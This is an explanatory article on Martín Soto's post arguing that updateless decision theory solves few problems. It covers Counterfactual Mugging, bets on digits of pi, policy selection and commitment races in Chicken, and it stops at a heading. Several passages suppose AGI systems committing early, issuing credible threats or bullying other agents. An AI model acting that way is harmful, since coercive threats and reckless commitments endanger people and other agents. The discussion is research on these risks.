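# Martín Soto's "Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems"

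## What the post claims and what "updateless" means

"Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems" is a post about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Martín Soto, an AI alignment researcher, published it on 8 February 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Roughly, an updateless agent picks the plan that looks best before it learns anything, and follows it even when something it learns later makes another action look better. Some people expect very capable AI systems to be updateless and therefore to deal peacefully with one another. Soto argues that there is little reason to expect this.

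Soto had heard the claim "X will/won't be a problem because superintelligences will just be Updateless" often enough in discussions to call it a motto. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human. X was usually either conflict among several powerful agents or acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate still cooperate because each can work out what the other would do.

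Soto rejects the motto on three grounds. As far as anyone knows, there is no fully satisfactory way of being updateless. Superintelligences would not become updateless automatically, and if they did, their bargaining would not improve drastically. The motto holds only if all three claims are false, so any one of them, if true, is enough to reject it. The third matters most for anyone worried about conflict, because if updatelessness does little for bargaining, it hardly matters how many superintelligences adopt it.

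Soto's first denial has support from Wei Dai, who started updateless decision theory (UDT), the family of theories on which agents should be updateless. Dai was the first to explicitly combine its two main ideas: not updating, and thinking of an agent as an algorithm that may be running in several places rather than as one physical object. In an exchange with Sylvester Kollin (SMK on LessWrong), which the site keeps under *All of SMK's Comments + Replies*, Dai said that people were excited at first because the new theories seemed to solve many open problems at once, but then they kept finding further problems with no clear fix. He now regards UDT more as a promising research direction than as a good decision theory, since nobody has found a rigorous formulation free of serious open problems.

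Soto wrote the post for lay readers, drawing on two strands of more technical work. One was a project on updatelessness towards mathematical facts with Abram Demski, who researches the foundations of rational agency. The other was discussions with staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI, about a variant that *Open-minded updatelessness* describes. In that variant, an agent that discovers a possibility it had never conceived of may revise its starting probabilities and then reconsider its plan. Throughout the sequence of posts *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness*, Soto explores the wider question of what goes wrong when decision theory and game theory are applied to agents that learn in a realistic way.

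Soto thinks most of the researchers involved agree with the post's message. They seem to agree that updatelessness is not a cure-all, but not on what agents should do instead. Daniel Herrmann, whom Soto thanks for discussions, would have agents update on everything, and Soto says the merits of the open-minded variant are still being debated.

An administrator of LessWrong, habryka, promoted the post to "curated", the site's mark for posts its moderators want more people to read. In a comment, habryka thought it fairly likely that a huge fraction of the future's value depends on how much better agents get at coordinating as they get smarter, which is the question behind the post. But habryka did not agree with all of it and found a few of its descriptions of updatelessness slightly off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on these theories, had made the same complaint at more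 length.

### Counterfactual Mugging

Soto introduces updatelessness through a thought experiment called Counterfactual Mugging. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, you can choose to pay $100 for nothing in return. If it lands tails, the person checks whether you would have paid on heads, and gives you $1,000 only if you would have. The game happens once, so you have no reputation to protect.

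Before the toss there are two plans to compare.

| Plan | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $450 is the average of the two outcomes: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000. If, before the toss, someone offers you a contract that forces you to pay on heads, you should sign it. An agent that cares only about expected money would pay up to $450 for it.

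Now suppose you signed nothing and the coin has landed heads. Paying would cost you $100 and gain you nothing, because the $1,000 was only available on tails, so you refuse. But the person offering the bet can foresee your refusal, so you would have received nothing if the coin had landed tails. An agent that reasons this way at each step gets an expected value of zero, although it would have bound itself in advance to paying, a plan with an expected value of $450.

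The puzzle depends on the check. Soto suggests imagining that the other party runs a copy of your decision procedure as though the coin had landed heads. A more realistic predictor would make mistakes, and Soto remarks that any accuracy better than chance is enough to produce the effect. With these sums, the required accuracy is slightly higher. If the predictor is right with probability *q* whichever plan you have, the plan to pay is worth 500*q* − 50 dollars and the plan to refuse is worth 500(1 − *q*), so paying is better only when *q* is above 0.55. A larger prize moves the threshold towards one half, which is presumably what Soto had in mind.

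A commenter pointed out a third plan, which is to fool the predictor. An agent that could pass as a payer and then keep its $100 would collect $500 in expectation, more than an honest payer gets. This plan wouldn't work against a good enough predictor, which the standard version of the puzzle assumes.

### Prior, policy and commitment

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes in a given piece of information. In this example, the information is how the coin fell, and the prior is one half for heads and one half for tails. A *policy* is a full plan that specifies what to do for each thing the agent might observe. "Pay if I see heads" and "refuse if I see heads" are parts of different policies.

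An *updateful* agent chooses each action using the probabilities it holds after learning something new. Once it has seen heads, it gives tails a probability of zero, so the $1,000 no longer counts in its calculation. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two best-known decision theories, are both updateful as usually presented. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it brings about, and under evidential decision theory, by the outcomes it is evidence for. An agent following either theory would keep the money after seeing heads.

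An *updateless* agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to its prior, and keeps to it whatever it learns later. It knows the coin has landed heads, but it still evaluates policies using the original probability of one half for each side. Paying is part of the better policy by that measure, so it pays. Soto defines updatelessness as "committing to maximize the expected value from the perspective of your prior". A *commitment* is a binding choice of future behaviour that the agent cannot revise, and an updateless agent acts as though it had made one even without a contract to bind it.

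Yudkowsky complained that parts of the post encourage readers to see updatelessness as a refusal to learn. An updateless agent can respond to what it sees as freely as any other agent. One commenter gave the example of a policy of pushing a red button on seeing a red light and a blue button on seeing a blue one, which causal, evidential and updateless decision theory would all endorse. But an updateless agent never lets an observation change how it ranks its policies. Soto accepted this account and said that the passages about agents "scared" of information were a caricature for illustration.

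Soto explains the difference between updateless and updateful agents by what they care about. Before the toss, the agent cares about what happens in both worlds. After seeing heads, an updateful agent stops caring about the tails world. Soto compares this to a change in the agent's goals, which helps explain why the earlier and later agent favor different actions. But an updateful agent can reply that its goals haven't changed and that it has only learned which world it is in.

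An agent can also fall between the two extremes, since endlessly many theories update on some kinds of information and not on others. Soto wrote about these theories two days later in "The lattice of partial updatelessness". They form a lattice rather than a single scale from updateful to updateless, because some of them can't be ranked against each other. For example, an agent that updates only on the first of two coins is neither more nor less updateless than one that updates only on the second, but an agent that updates on neither coin is more updateless than both.

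Kollin has pointed out that academic philosophers described approaches similar to updatelessness well before anyone wrote about them on LessWrong. One is "resolute choice", which Edward McClennen set out in a 1990 book. Dai agreed that cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham published in 2010, looks equivalent to updateless versions of causal and evidential decision theory, but knew of no academic work that combined updatelessness with the view of the agent as an algorithm.

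### Is an agent that wants to be bound inconsistent?

Soto says that causal and evidential decision theory suffer from "dynamic instability", because agents that follow them want to commit to paying but do not pay if they have not committed. Soto considers complete updatelessness the only stable option. Kollin objected that this was not quite right if Soto meant "dynamic inconsistency", the term philosophers use.

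In the academic sense, an agent is dynamically inconsistent when it adopts a plan, starts to follow it, and later abandons it. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz starts from the closely related intuition that an agent that can rationally choose a plan can also rationally carry it out. He considers cases in which no relevant information arrives between choices, whereas in Counterfactual Mugging some does. Whether a refuser violates this sort of principle depends on how it planned. A *naive* planner is inconsistent by any standard, because it picks the plan that looks best before the toss, which is to pay, and then drops it on seeing heads.

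A *sophisticated* planner reasons backwards. It predicts that it will refuse to pay if the coin lands heads, so it rules out paying as a plan it would not carry out. It plans to refuse, and does so when it sees heads. It correctly expects to make nothing from the bet, and it never departs from its plan. Kollin's counterexample was sophisticated choice, which Kollin called the standard philosophical theory of the matter. A planner that follows it does not pay but is still dynamically consistent.

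Dai suspected that Soto meant something different and had left it too vague. It is arguable whether a sophisticated planner would "want to commit" to paying, since it would be better off bound but knows that an unenforced promise is futile. Dai suggested a cleaner test, called "self-endorsement". An agent passes if, given the power to rewrite itself to follow any decision theory, it would keep the one it has. The sophisticated planner seems to fail, because before it learns how the coin landed it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

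Kollin saw the idea as related to what philosophers call self-recommendation. Richard Pettigrew, for example, calls a decision theory self-recommending if an agent who uses it to choose a decision theory is permitted to choose that same theory. Kollin was less sure than Dai whether theories of planning over time pass this test, and thought the answer might depend on how those theories are spelled out, but agreed that sophisticated choice seems like it could undermine itself.

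Soto confirmed that Dai had read the post correctly. Soto calls a theory dynamically stable if its followers never need commitments, which means they always act as they would under the theory's resolute version, where they can bind themselves to a policy. This definition doesn't conflict with Kollin's example. The sophisticated planner is consistent because it does what it planned, but unstable because a binding contract would have earned it $450.

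With the terms settled, Kollin asked whether instability in this sense is a fault. The definition looked a bit question-begging. It compares a theory with a version of itself that sticks to its policies, and someone who thinks it right to refuse on heads will not be troubled to learn that a resolute agent would have paid. Dai's test gives critics of updateful theories a slightly stronger argument, since it does sound bad for a theory to recommend its own replacement. But that recommendation comes from the agent before the toss, and the dispute is about whether that earlier agent should overrule the later, better-informed one.

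Dai was unsure about paying in Counterfactual Mugging, which he saw as an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer, but was more certain that people should build AI systems that do pay. These attitudes fit together because a machine's designer chooses its policy before the coin is tossed, when the $450 still counts, while a person who has seen the coin land heads sees only the $100 loss.

Soto writes that the choice among decision theories is completely open, partly because no objective measure exists for comparing how well they do. In the comments, Soto admitted to sharing the intuition in favour of choosing from the prior, but thought that other considerations count against it. Soto's case against the motto requires only that an agent can gain by binding itself early, because that gives the agent a reason to do so while it still knows very little. The case does not depend on whether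 instability is a fault.

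## Case one: a bet on a digit of pi, and which prior to keep

Soto's next example replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, which an agent could work out at any time by thinking, whereas it can't learn the result of a coin flip until the coin lands.

The bet has the same terms as Counterfactual Mugging, but the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. You haven't computed the digit, so your prior is one half for each, and the plan to pay is again worth $450. (Soto assumes that the other party didn't pick a digit they knew to be even, which they could show by asking you for a random number before describing the game.) Your ignorance of the digit is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle.

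If you compute the digit, find that it is even, and act on that, you refuse, as an updateful agent does on seeing heads, so this plan too is worth zero. You do better if your choice doesn't depend on the digit. Soto calls this gain "strategicness", or in plainer words, *strategic benefit*.

But the digit might be useful for something else. According to standard theorems on the value of information, free information can't lower an agent's expected payoff as long as nobody reacts to what the agent knows. Mathematical knowledge also tends to be useful in ways that are hard to foresee. So the agent has reasons both to use the digit and to ignore it, and the same goes for the hundredth digit, the tenth, and Fermat's Last Theorem. People already act on some mathematical facts like these, and there are infinitely many others they haven't learned.

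### Learning everything first

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which parts to use, because the procedure that makes this decision either depends on the information or doesn't. If it does, an agent that knows the digit is even will use that fact when someone offers the bet, and a predictor can foresee this. If it doesn't, the agent has chosen without the information, which is the same as being updateless.

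An agent that is updateless in this sense gives up less than it seems to, because it can still act on the digit wherever its policy tells it to. In a footnote, Soto imagines that the only other use for the digit is a television quiz whose host asks whether it is even or odd. Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer wins $200 and that the agent expects both the quiz and the bet.

| Policy | Bet | Quiz | Total expected value |
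|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the digit | $450 | $100 | $550 |
| Use the digit in both | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Use the digit only in the quiz | $450 | $200 | $650 |

The agent gets the full value of both the bet and the quiz by using the digit only in the quiz, and it can choose this policy before it has computed anything.

This works because the agent knows which situations it will face. Soto replies that agents usually don't know this. They can't list when a fact will help or hurt them, and they may not even know which facts they could learn. An agent that fixes its policy early has to fill these gaps with guesses, so it gets the strategic benefit by relying on a poor prior. The trade-off is therefore practical rather than a contradiction, and its size depends on how bad the early prior is.

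### Policy selection

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski had already tried to build an agent that takes its policy from an early prior but also uses knowledge it gains later. His method relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works roughly like a market in which simple programs bet on which statements are true, and the prices serve as probabilities. The agent has time to run the inductor for *n* steps, and proceeds as follows.

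1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*), which gives it crude beliefs.
2. It considers a set of policies. Each is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after *n* steps and returns an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest expected value according to the crude beliefs.
4. It runs the inductor for the full *n* steps, feeds the improved beliefs to the chosen policy, and takes the action that comes out.

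Suppose the digit takes a million steps to compute, *f*(*n*) is a thousand and *n* is a billion. After a thousand steps the inductor still assigns even and odd a probability of about one half each, so the agent picks a policy of paying. After a billion steps the inductor has learned that the digit is even, but the agent still pays. For other purposes, the policy can use everything the inductor has learned.

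If the digit took only 500 steps to compute, the crude beliefs would already include it and the agent would refuse to pay. When *f* grows more slowly, the agent can compute fewer digits at the early stage, so it pays in more of these bets. But it then chooses its policy using cruder beliefs, and takes longer to arrive at sensible ones. Anyone who wants to take the bet on easier digits has "to accept crazier possibilities", as Demski put it. He considers this a real trade-off, and complains that policy selection gives no guidance on which *f* to choose.

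Demski called the method a dirty hack, though one that solved more problems at once than any other he knew of. His results describe what the agent does in the limit as *n* grows, not how well it does at any particular *n*. He also thinks no choice of *f* will solve a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as a random experiment. According to his proof sketch, the agent eventually crosses only as an experiment, however slowly *f* grows.

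One commenter asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Years later, another replied that extra stages give more protection against unwanted information but leave the first choice to a sillier reasoner. It is still unclear how fast *f* should grow.

The title of Soto's post echoes Demski's, but the two writers disagree less than the titles suggest. When they built a framework together on logical inductors, it left open what exactly to update on, which Soto calls a "free parameter". In policy selection, *f* is that parameter, since it determines which facts arrive early enough to influence the choice of policy. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), written with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, Demski says the version of UDT that the joint project produced is "not a very good one".

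### Updating on computations only

Soto considers several other possible solutions. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The agent needs a prior about how computations affect one another, and the theory doesn't specify when to stop improving it. A researcher who writes as Diffractor has unpublished results suggesting that good updateless policies are not very hard to compute if the world contains few "information traps", which are facts that leave an agent worse off for learning them. Herrmann's fully updateful agent doesn't have to decide when to stop updating, but it refuses to pay in both the coin bet and the pi bet.

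A commenter suggested drawing the line between computations and observations, so that the agent updates only on computations. Such an agent pays when the coin lands heads, but refuses once it has computed that the digit is even. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and in the situations the commenter expects to be common, it can still cooperate with agents that predict it. It does badly in bets like the one on pi, but the commenter saw no reason to expect many of those. If one did come up, the agent might be able to bind itself another way, such as by building another agent that pays.

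Soto raised two objections. The first comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths about the world. Soto was willing to assume that all the agents who matter would draw the boundary in the same place. Soto worried more that other agents might not give up the gains from ignoring logical facts. An agent could safely give them up if it were sure that everyone else had, but agents may start with very different priors and make commitments before their beliefs have had time to converge. Binding itself by other means doesn't help the agent much either, because it has to choose that commitment early, when it has hardly thought about anything.

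The commenter didn't see the vagueness, because once a designer has specified a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive, anything the agent works out internally is a computation. That seems a good answer for someone building an agent, who can stipulate the channel. On the other objection, the commenter couldn't see why it mattered that some agents were updateless about logic, and asked for a realistic case of bargaining in which this helps. Soto's examples seemed to show it leading to terrible decisions. Soto was short of time and the exchange ended there. The commenter was still willing to lose some value in return for a theory that never discourages thinking.

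### Revising the prior without updating on evidence

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Kollin proposed a different approach, for agents that have entirely failed to think of some possibility, like someone playing a board game who doesn't know one of the rules. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan even after discovering such a possibility. An open-minded one works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had known of the possibility, then switches to the policy that is best by those probabilities, out of the ones still open to it.

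The bet on pi can illustrate the difference. Suppose it had never occurred to an open-minded agent that people who offer this bet might look for even digits, and now it does. Paying has positive expected value only if the probability of "even" is below 10/11. If the agent decides that it should have started with 0.95, the expected value of paying is 0.95 × (−$100) + 0.05 × $1,000 = −$45, so it refuses. But if it had only computed the digit and found it to be even, it would not have this reason to refuse, because it already knew that this was possible.

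The theory leaves open how an agent should set its new prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed, but other philosophers have objected that a discovery can itself be evidence about the old possibilities. The theory also doesn't cover logical uncertainty, so it doesn't settle what to do about the digit itself. And an open-minded agent can be exploited, since another agent may bring up a possibility in order to profit from the revision. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show that in general an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this exploitation, and they would rather it follow the best policy.

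Soto thinks open-mindedness leaves the trade-off in place and is a way to explore which partial commitments look good given what people currently know about game theory. A commenter replied that if an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could hurt it, such as others who would punish it, and gives them enough weight, then the theory itself can recommend that the agent stop. Without such reasons, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to believe that staying open-minded will do harm, so the agent should carry on. This is a reasonable defence of open-mindedness as a standard for good decisions. But Soto's point was about whether the agent keeps its strategic benefit, and the reply doesn't show that it does.

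### Demski's defence of a changing prior

The name now applies to more than the original theory. Demski's definition on LessWrong's topic page *Open-minded updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, covers any attempt to allow some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence. His argument for allowing such changes, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), starts from a version of the coin bet in which the predictor returns every week and uses the same toss each time.

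If the coin landed heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 every week. If it had landed tails, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on heads. (Demski swaps heads and tails.) An agent with a fixed prior of one half always values paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 a week. If it sees heads, it pays $5,200 a year for as long as the predictor keeps asking.

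Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish, especially if the bet were on a digit of pi. Several commenters were happy to keep paying, and one saw no difference between this and a single bet with a recurring payment. Demski conceded in the comments that the example works only on people who already share his intuition, and that Lizard World, another example from the same post, is more persuasive.

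In Lizard World, an agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living among lizards who richly reward anyone with an updateful policy. The agent finds itself on Earth. If it is updateless, it still judges policies by the prior, so it refuses to pay in Counterfactual Mugging because the lizards would reward that policy, even though it knows it will never meet them. Agents need broad priors to learn what kind of world they are in, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds like this one.

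A commenter pointed out that any agent can have an odd prior. For example, it might be convinced that a God who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski agreed, but thought updateless agents were worse off because they have both this problem and the lizard problem. Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding the opposite behaviour might cancel out the lizards. Demski admitted he had overstated his case, but doubted that everything would cancel.

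Soto suggests a possible requirement called Eventual Learning, though he doesn't fully endorse it. At time *t*, the agent is updateless with respect to the beliefs it held at an earlier time *f*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) grows without limit. If the delay is one year, an agent that sees heads pays for 52 weeks and then stops. But a predictor that foresees this would have paid only $520,000 on tails, instead of $10,000 a week forever. This is much like policy selection, and again nothing determines how fast *f* should grow. Soto has similarly described real agents as a small reasoner that sets policy for a bigger one and learns much more slowly than the bigger one does.

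Demski also sketches a way for the heads and tails sides to bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times. The agent multiplies its final wealth on the heads side by its final wealth on the tails side, instead of averaging the two.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
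| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The product is largest if the agent pays twice. A commenter objected that an agent that updates loses what it would have gained by not updating. Demski replied that an agent facing many such bets can pay in some and refuse in others, and so get some of the benefits of both updating and not updating. The commenter accepted this but maintained that the agent must still choose between them in each single bet. Demski saw no conflict between the two views, and there doesn't seem to be one.

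His deeper argument is that people don't know what their prior is. Designers might have narrowed theirs down to two candidates and be unable to tell which is right, although the AI system they are building will be able to. They would want it to find out and act on the answer rather than keep averaging the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. One of the original authors commented that their version already allowed for this, because an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting on how to set priors.

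### When an updateless agent learns anyway

A bad prior does less damage if the agent can act as though it had updated. Demski and colleagues show when it can, using a version of Counterfactual Mugging with stakes of $10 and $100. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

Suppose the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses the agent actually saw. Then the agent should use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses the estimate is 11/12, so it refuses. Now suppose the predictor considers what the agent would do after every series of tosses it might have seen, and pays out on tails with the overall probability that the agent would pay. Then the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. The agent is updateless in both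 cases, but it uses the evidence only when the predictor does too.

If this carried over to mathematics, an agent could start with terrible beliefs about pi and still act sensibly most of the time. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to carry it over, partly because it is unclear what an agent has observed when it has merely thought for longer.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski considers cases in which an updateless agent would not learn. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and an AI system can quickly find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and otherwise each is worth nothing. Finding out and acting on the answer has an expected value of 95, compared with only 50 for making rainbows regardless. An updateless system would therefore choose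 to find out.

Now suppose people care as much about the world where their values were different as about their own. Diffractor named such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Making rainbows regardless is now worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, because people who value rainbows get them in both worlds. Finding out is still worth 95, so the updateless system makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

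A commenter thought this was the right answer, since on these assumptions it doesn't matter which world is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that the one-half probabilities represent uncertainty about what people truly value. If they truly value puppies, a universe of rainbows is a catastrophe the system could have avoided.

His solution is to make the hypotheses bargain. Each has a fallback, which is what it would get from an agent that updates. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over these fallbacks:

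∏ᵢ ( E[*u* | *H*ᵢ, π] − E[*u* | *H*ᵢ, π_b] )

Here *u* is utility, the *H*ᵢ are the hypotheses and π_b is the updateful policy. In the nosy version, the fallbacks are 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis. From there, utility can't rise under one hypothesis without falling under the other, so the system can do no better than find out which is true. The chosen policy is still the best one by some prior, which Demski calls the "fair prior" to distinguish it from the "honest prior" that expresses what the agent believes. He admits that the method fails if the utilities under two hypotheses are exactly opposed. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product can't rise above zero, and the agent has no reason to choose improvements that would raise utility under all the other hypotheses.

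The bet on pi shows another limit of bargaining between hypotheses. If the hypotheses are "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd", both have a fallback of zero, because an updateful agent refuses to pay. Paying would lose $100 under the "even" hypothesis, so the product of the gains would be negative and the bargaining agent would refuse too. Demski noticed in 2024 that such a bargain offers no gain under the losing hypothesis. His example with five visits avoids this only because it sets the fallback at zero instead of the $500 that a refuser keeps. But if the hypotheses are broader theories of the world that leave the digit open, the expected gain under each is $450, and the agent pays. The way the prior is divided into hypotheses therefore determines which facts the agent will update on, so this choice is again Soto's free parameter.

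## Case two: two players in a game of Chicken

Soto grants that almost nobody will ever face Counterfactual Mugging, but thinks equivalent situations are the norm when several agents interact. The post's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Each wants the other to swerve, but both want above all to avoid a crash.

Soto doesn't put numbers on the game. Suppose, for illustration, that the payoffs are as follows, with yours first in each cell.

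| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| You go straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Your *best response*, the action that gives you the most if you take the other driver's behaviour as fixed, is to do the opposite of what the other driver does. If nothing you do can affect the other driver's move, looking first is never worse than choosing blind. Say the other driver swerves with probability 0.9 whatever you do. Looking first gives you 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, while going straight without looking gives you 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. Swerving without looking also gives you −0.1.

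If the other driver can find out that you will look at their move and then respond to it, they can commit to going straight and be sure of winning. You then swerve and get −1.

Suppose you commit first instead, by throwing your steering wheel out of the window in full view. If *r* is the probability that the other driver then gives way, you expect *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × (−10) = 11*r* − 10. That is better than the −1 you expect from waiting if *r* exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82. A driver who puts *r* at 0.9 expects −0.1 from committing, and so commits. If both drivers think this way, they both commit and each gets −10.

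Both drivers were badly wrong about *r*, and might have noticed if they had thought for longer about a rival in the same position. But each was afraid that thinking for longer would lose them the race. If they had instead expected waiting to end with both of them swerving (worth 0), committing would have looked better only for *r* above 10/11, and two drivers who put *r* at 0.9 would both have waited.

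### Bullies and cowards

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described this kind of situation in August 2019 in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by committing before learning or thinking about the others, so all of them may commit too early.

His argument concerns "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. They are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats, however unfair. Reputation usually limits this, since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, the consequentialist that commits first can largely control what the later ones do.

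Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and who moves "first" depends on which commitments each agent knows about when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose a driver will commit on Tuesday without thinking about the opponent. If the opponent predicts this on Monday and decides to swerve, the Tuesday driver has still moved first in Kokotajlo's sense.

This puts agents under pressure to commit before they think. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo had already compared going updateless to making a whole bunch of commitments at once. Consequentialists have a strong incentive to go updateless as soon as possible, but no real agent can foresee everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory first. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he had no way to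 bind himself. He suspected that every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led him to behave disastrously, though he said he had no clear example.

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may fail to foresee the crash and choose a better commitment, because the race pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, might therefore fix its commitments while it is still more foolish than its builders in the ways that matter.

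AI systems might carry out costly threats even though people seldom do. An AGI could bind itself for life by altering its code, which people can hardly do, and Kokotajlo thinks it could also make its threats credible more easily. Some systems may be hard to retaliate against, or may not believe that other powerful agents exist who would bully them for showing weakness. And people do fight and threaten one another, especially under anarchy. Kokotajlo hoped that any system gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and so never become dangerous, but would not count on it.

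One commenter suggested a way out of the race. A commitment works only if the other driver learns of it, so a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. If both do, neither has any reason to throw the wheel away. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the driver commits to acting on prior beliefs, hoping the other will see this and give way. Two drivers who each expect the other to be looking can still crash.

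A similar idea lay behind *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Its author first argued that an agent can resist another agent's influence by committing before simulating that agent. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then hoped only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

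Another commenter recommended commitments with exceptions, such as "unless I find an agent with commitment X". Kokotajlo answered that the agent must still choose its exceptions and may not think of the right ones for a long time. While thinking, it may also realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it does, and a coward would then make an exception for them. In Chicken, a driver who makes an exception for everyone who has committed is again checking what the other driver has done before deciding whether to swerve.

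A commenter quoted a 1984 passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit described this danger before it had a name. Parfit imagines two people on an island. One always carries out threats, has a bomb that could destroy the island, and uses it to force the other to work. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the bully briefly forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut, and both die. Each had good reason to acquire the disposition that killed them. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to become someone who ignores threats, even though ignoring this one is irrational. An updateful agent would say something similar about paying in Counterfactual Mugging.

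### Why thinking about the opponent can be costly

Kokotajlo described the race and its link to updatelessness more than four years before Soto's post. Soto adds that the race involves the same trade-off as the bet on pi, with the opponent's move in place of the digit. If you let your action depend on the opponent's move, you can always avoid a crash, but the opponent can use this to control you. If you are updateless, like the driver who commits at *r* = 0.9, you keep the strategic benefit but have to trust your prior about how the opponent will react.

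An agent can learn about its opponent without watching the other car. In Soto's view, a rough guess at what the other driver will do, or a little thought about the game's incentives, may already reveal something the agent would have done better not to act on.

One commenter couldn't see how updateless agents could race, since an agent calculating its decision only discovers what its program was always going to output. Soto replied that neither agent knows this output in advance, and that each may believe its own reasoning affects the other's. A driver that thought the two choices were independent would have no reason to race. But a driver would have a reason not to simulate its opponent if it believed that the opponent was running a crude simulation of it, would notice being simulated in return, and would then be aggressive. Soto suspects that such beliefs are unusual, but worries that an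 AGI might act on them early, while many of its opinions are still strange.

### When both players are updateless

Demski had already argued, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), that UDT gives agents no good way to coordinate with each other. UDT does work well against updateful agents, however. If players can find out each other's strategies, as game theorists usually assume, an updateful driver has to respond to whatever policy the UDT agent has chosen. The UDT agent can therefore bully the updateful driver, or make itself impossible to bully.

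Two UDT agents can't both have this advantage. Each must choose a policy without seeing the other's, which Demski compares to writing decisions on slips of paper with "no peeking". In Chicken, they therefore have no way to settle who swerves. Agents that follow other theories may also have to choose at the same time, but they can use past experience to guess what the other will do, whereas a UDT agent has to choose its policy from its prior.

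Demski suspects that agents need to learn in order to coordinate. Game theorists usually explain how players settle on a stable combination of strategies by assuming they play many times, in reality or in their imagination. Even repeated play doesn't guarantee a good result, because repeated games have many stable outcomes and some are very bad for everyone.

Moving early also makes the choice harder. The agent has less time to choose a policy, which is more complicated than a single action, and its way of choosing must be simple enough for others to predict. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He had hoped that UDT agents might recognise one another and cooperate, but existing models of such cooperation covered only special cases or relied on unrealistic assumptions.

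A commenter argued that nobody could exploit a UDT agent for thinking more. Such an agent swerves for a madman who always goes straight. But if a clever opponent becomes a madman to take advantage of this, the agent can crash on purpose, and an opponent who foresaw the crash would never have gone mad. The commenter then specified such an agent, which searches for proofs about what follows from each of its actions and takes the action with the best guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, it swerves unless it can prove that the opponent will swerve.

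Another commenter asked how a person should drive against a version of the agent with vastly more computing power. The person should go straight, because the agent will simulate them, find that they don't swerve, and swerve itself. The first commenter agreed that the agent would swerve. So the better predictor loses because it predicts its opponent correctly. To avoid this, the agent would have to be updateless about logic, which means not treating what it has proved about the opponent as fixed. As the second commenter said, nobody knows how to do that in general.

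### Yudkowsky's objection

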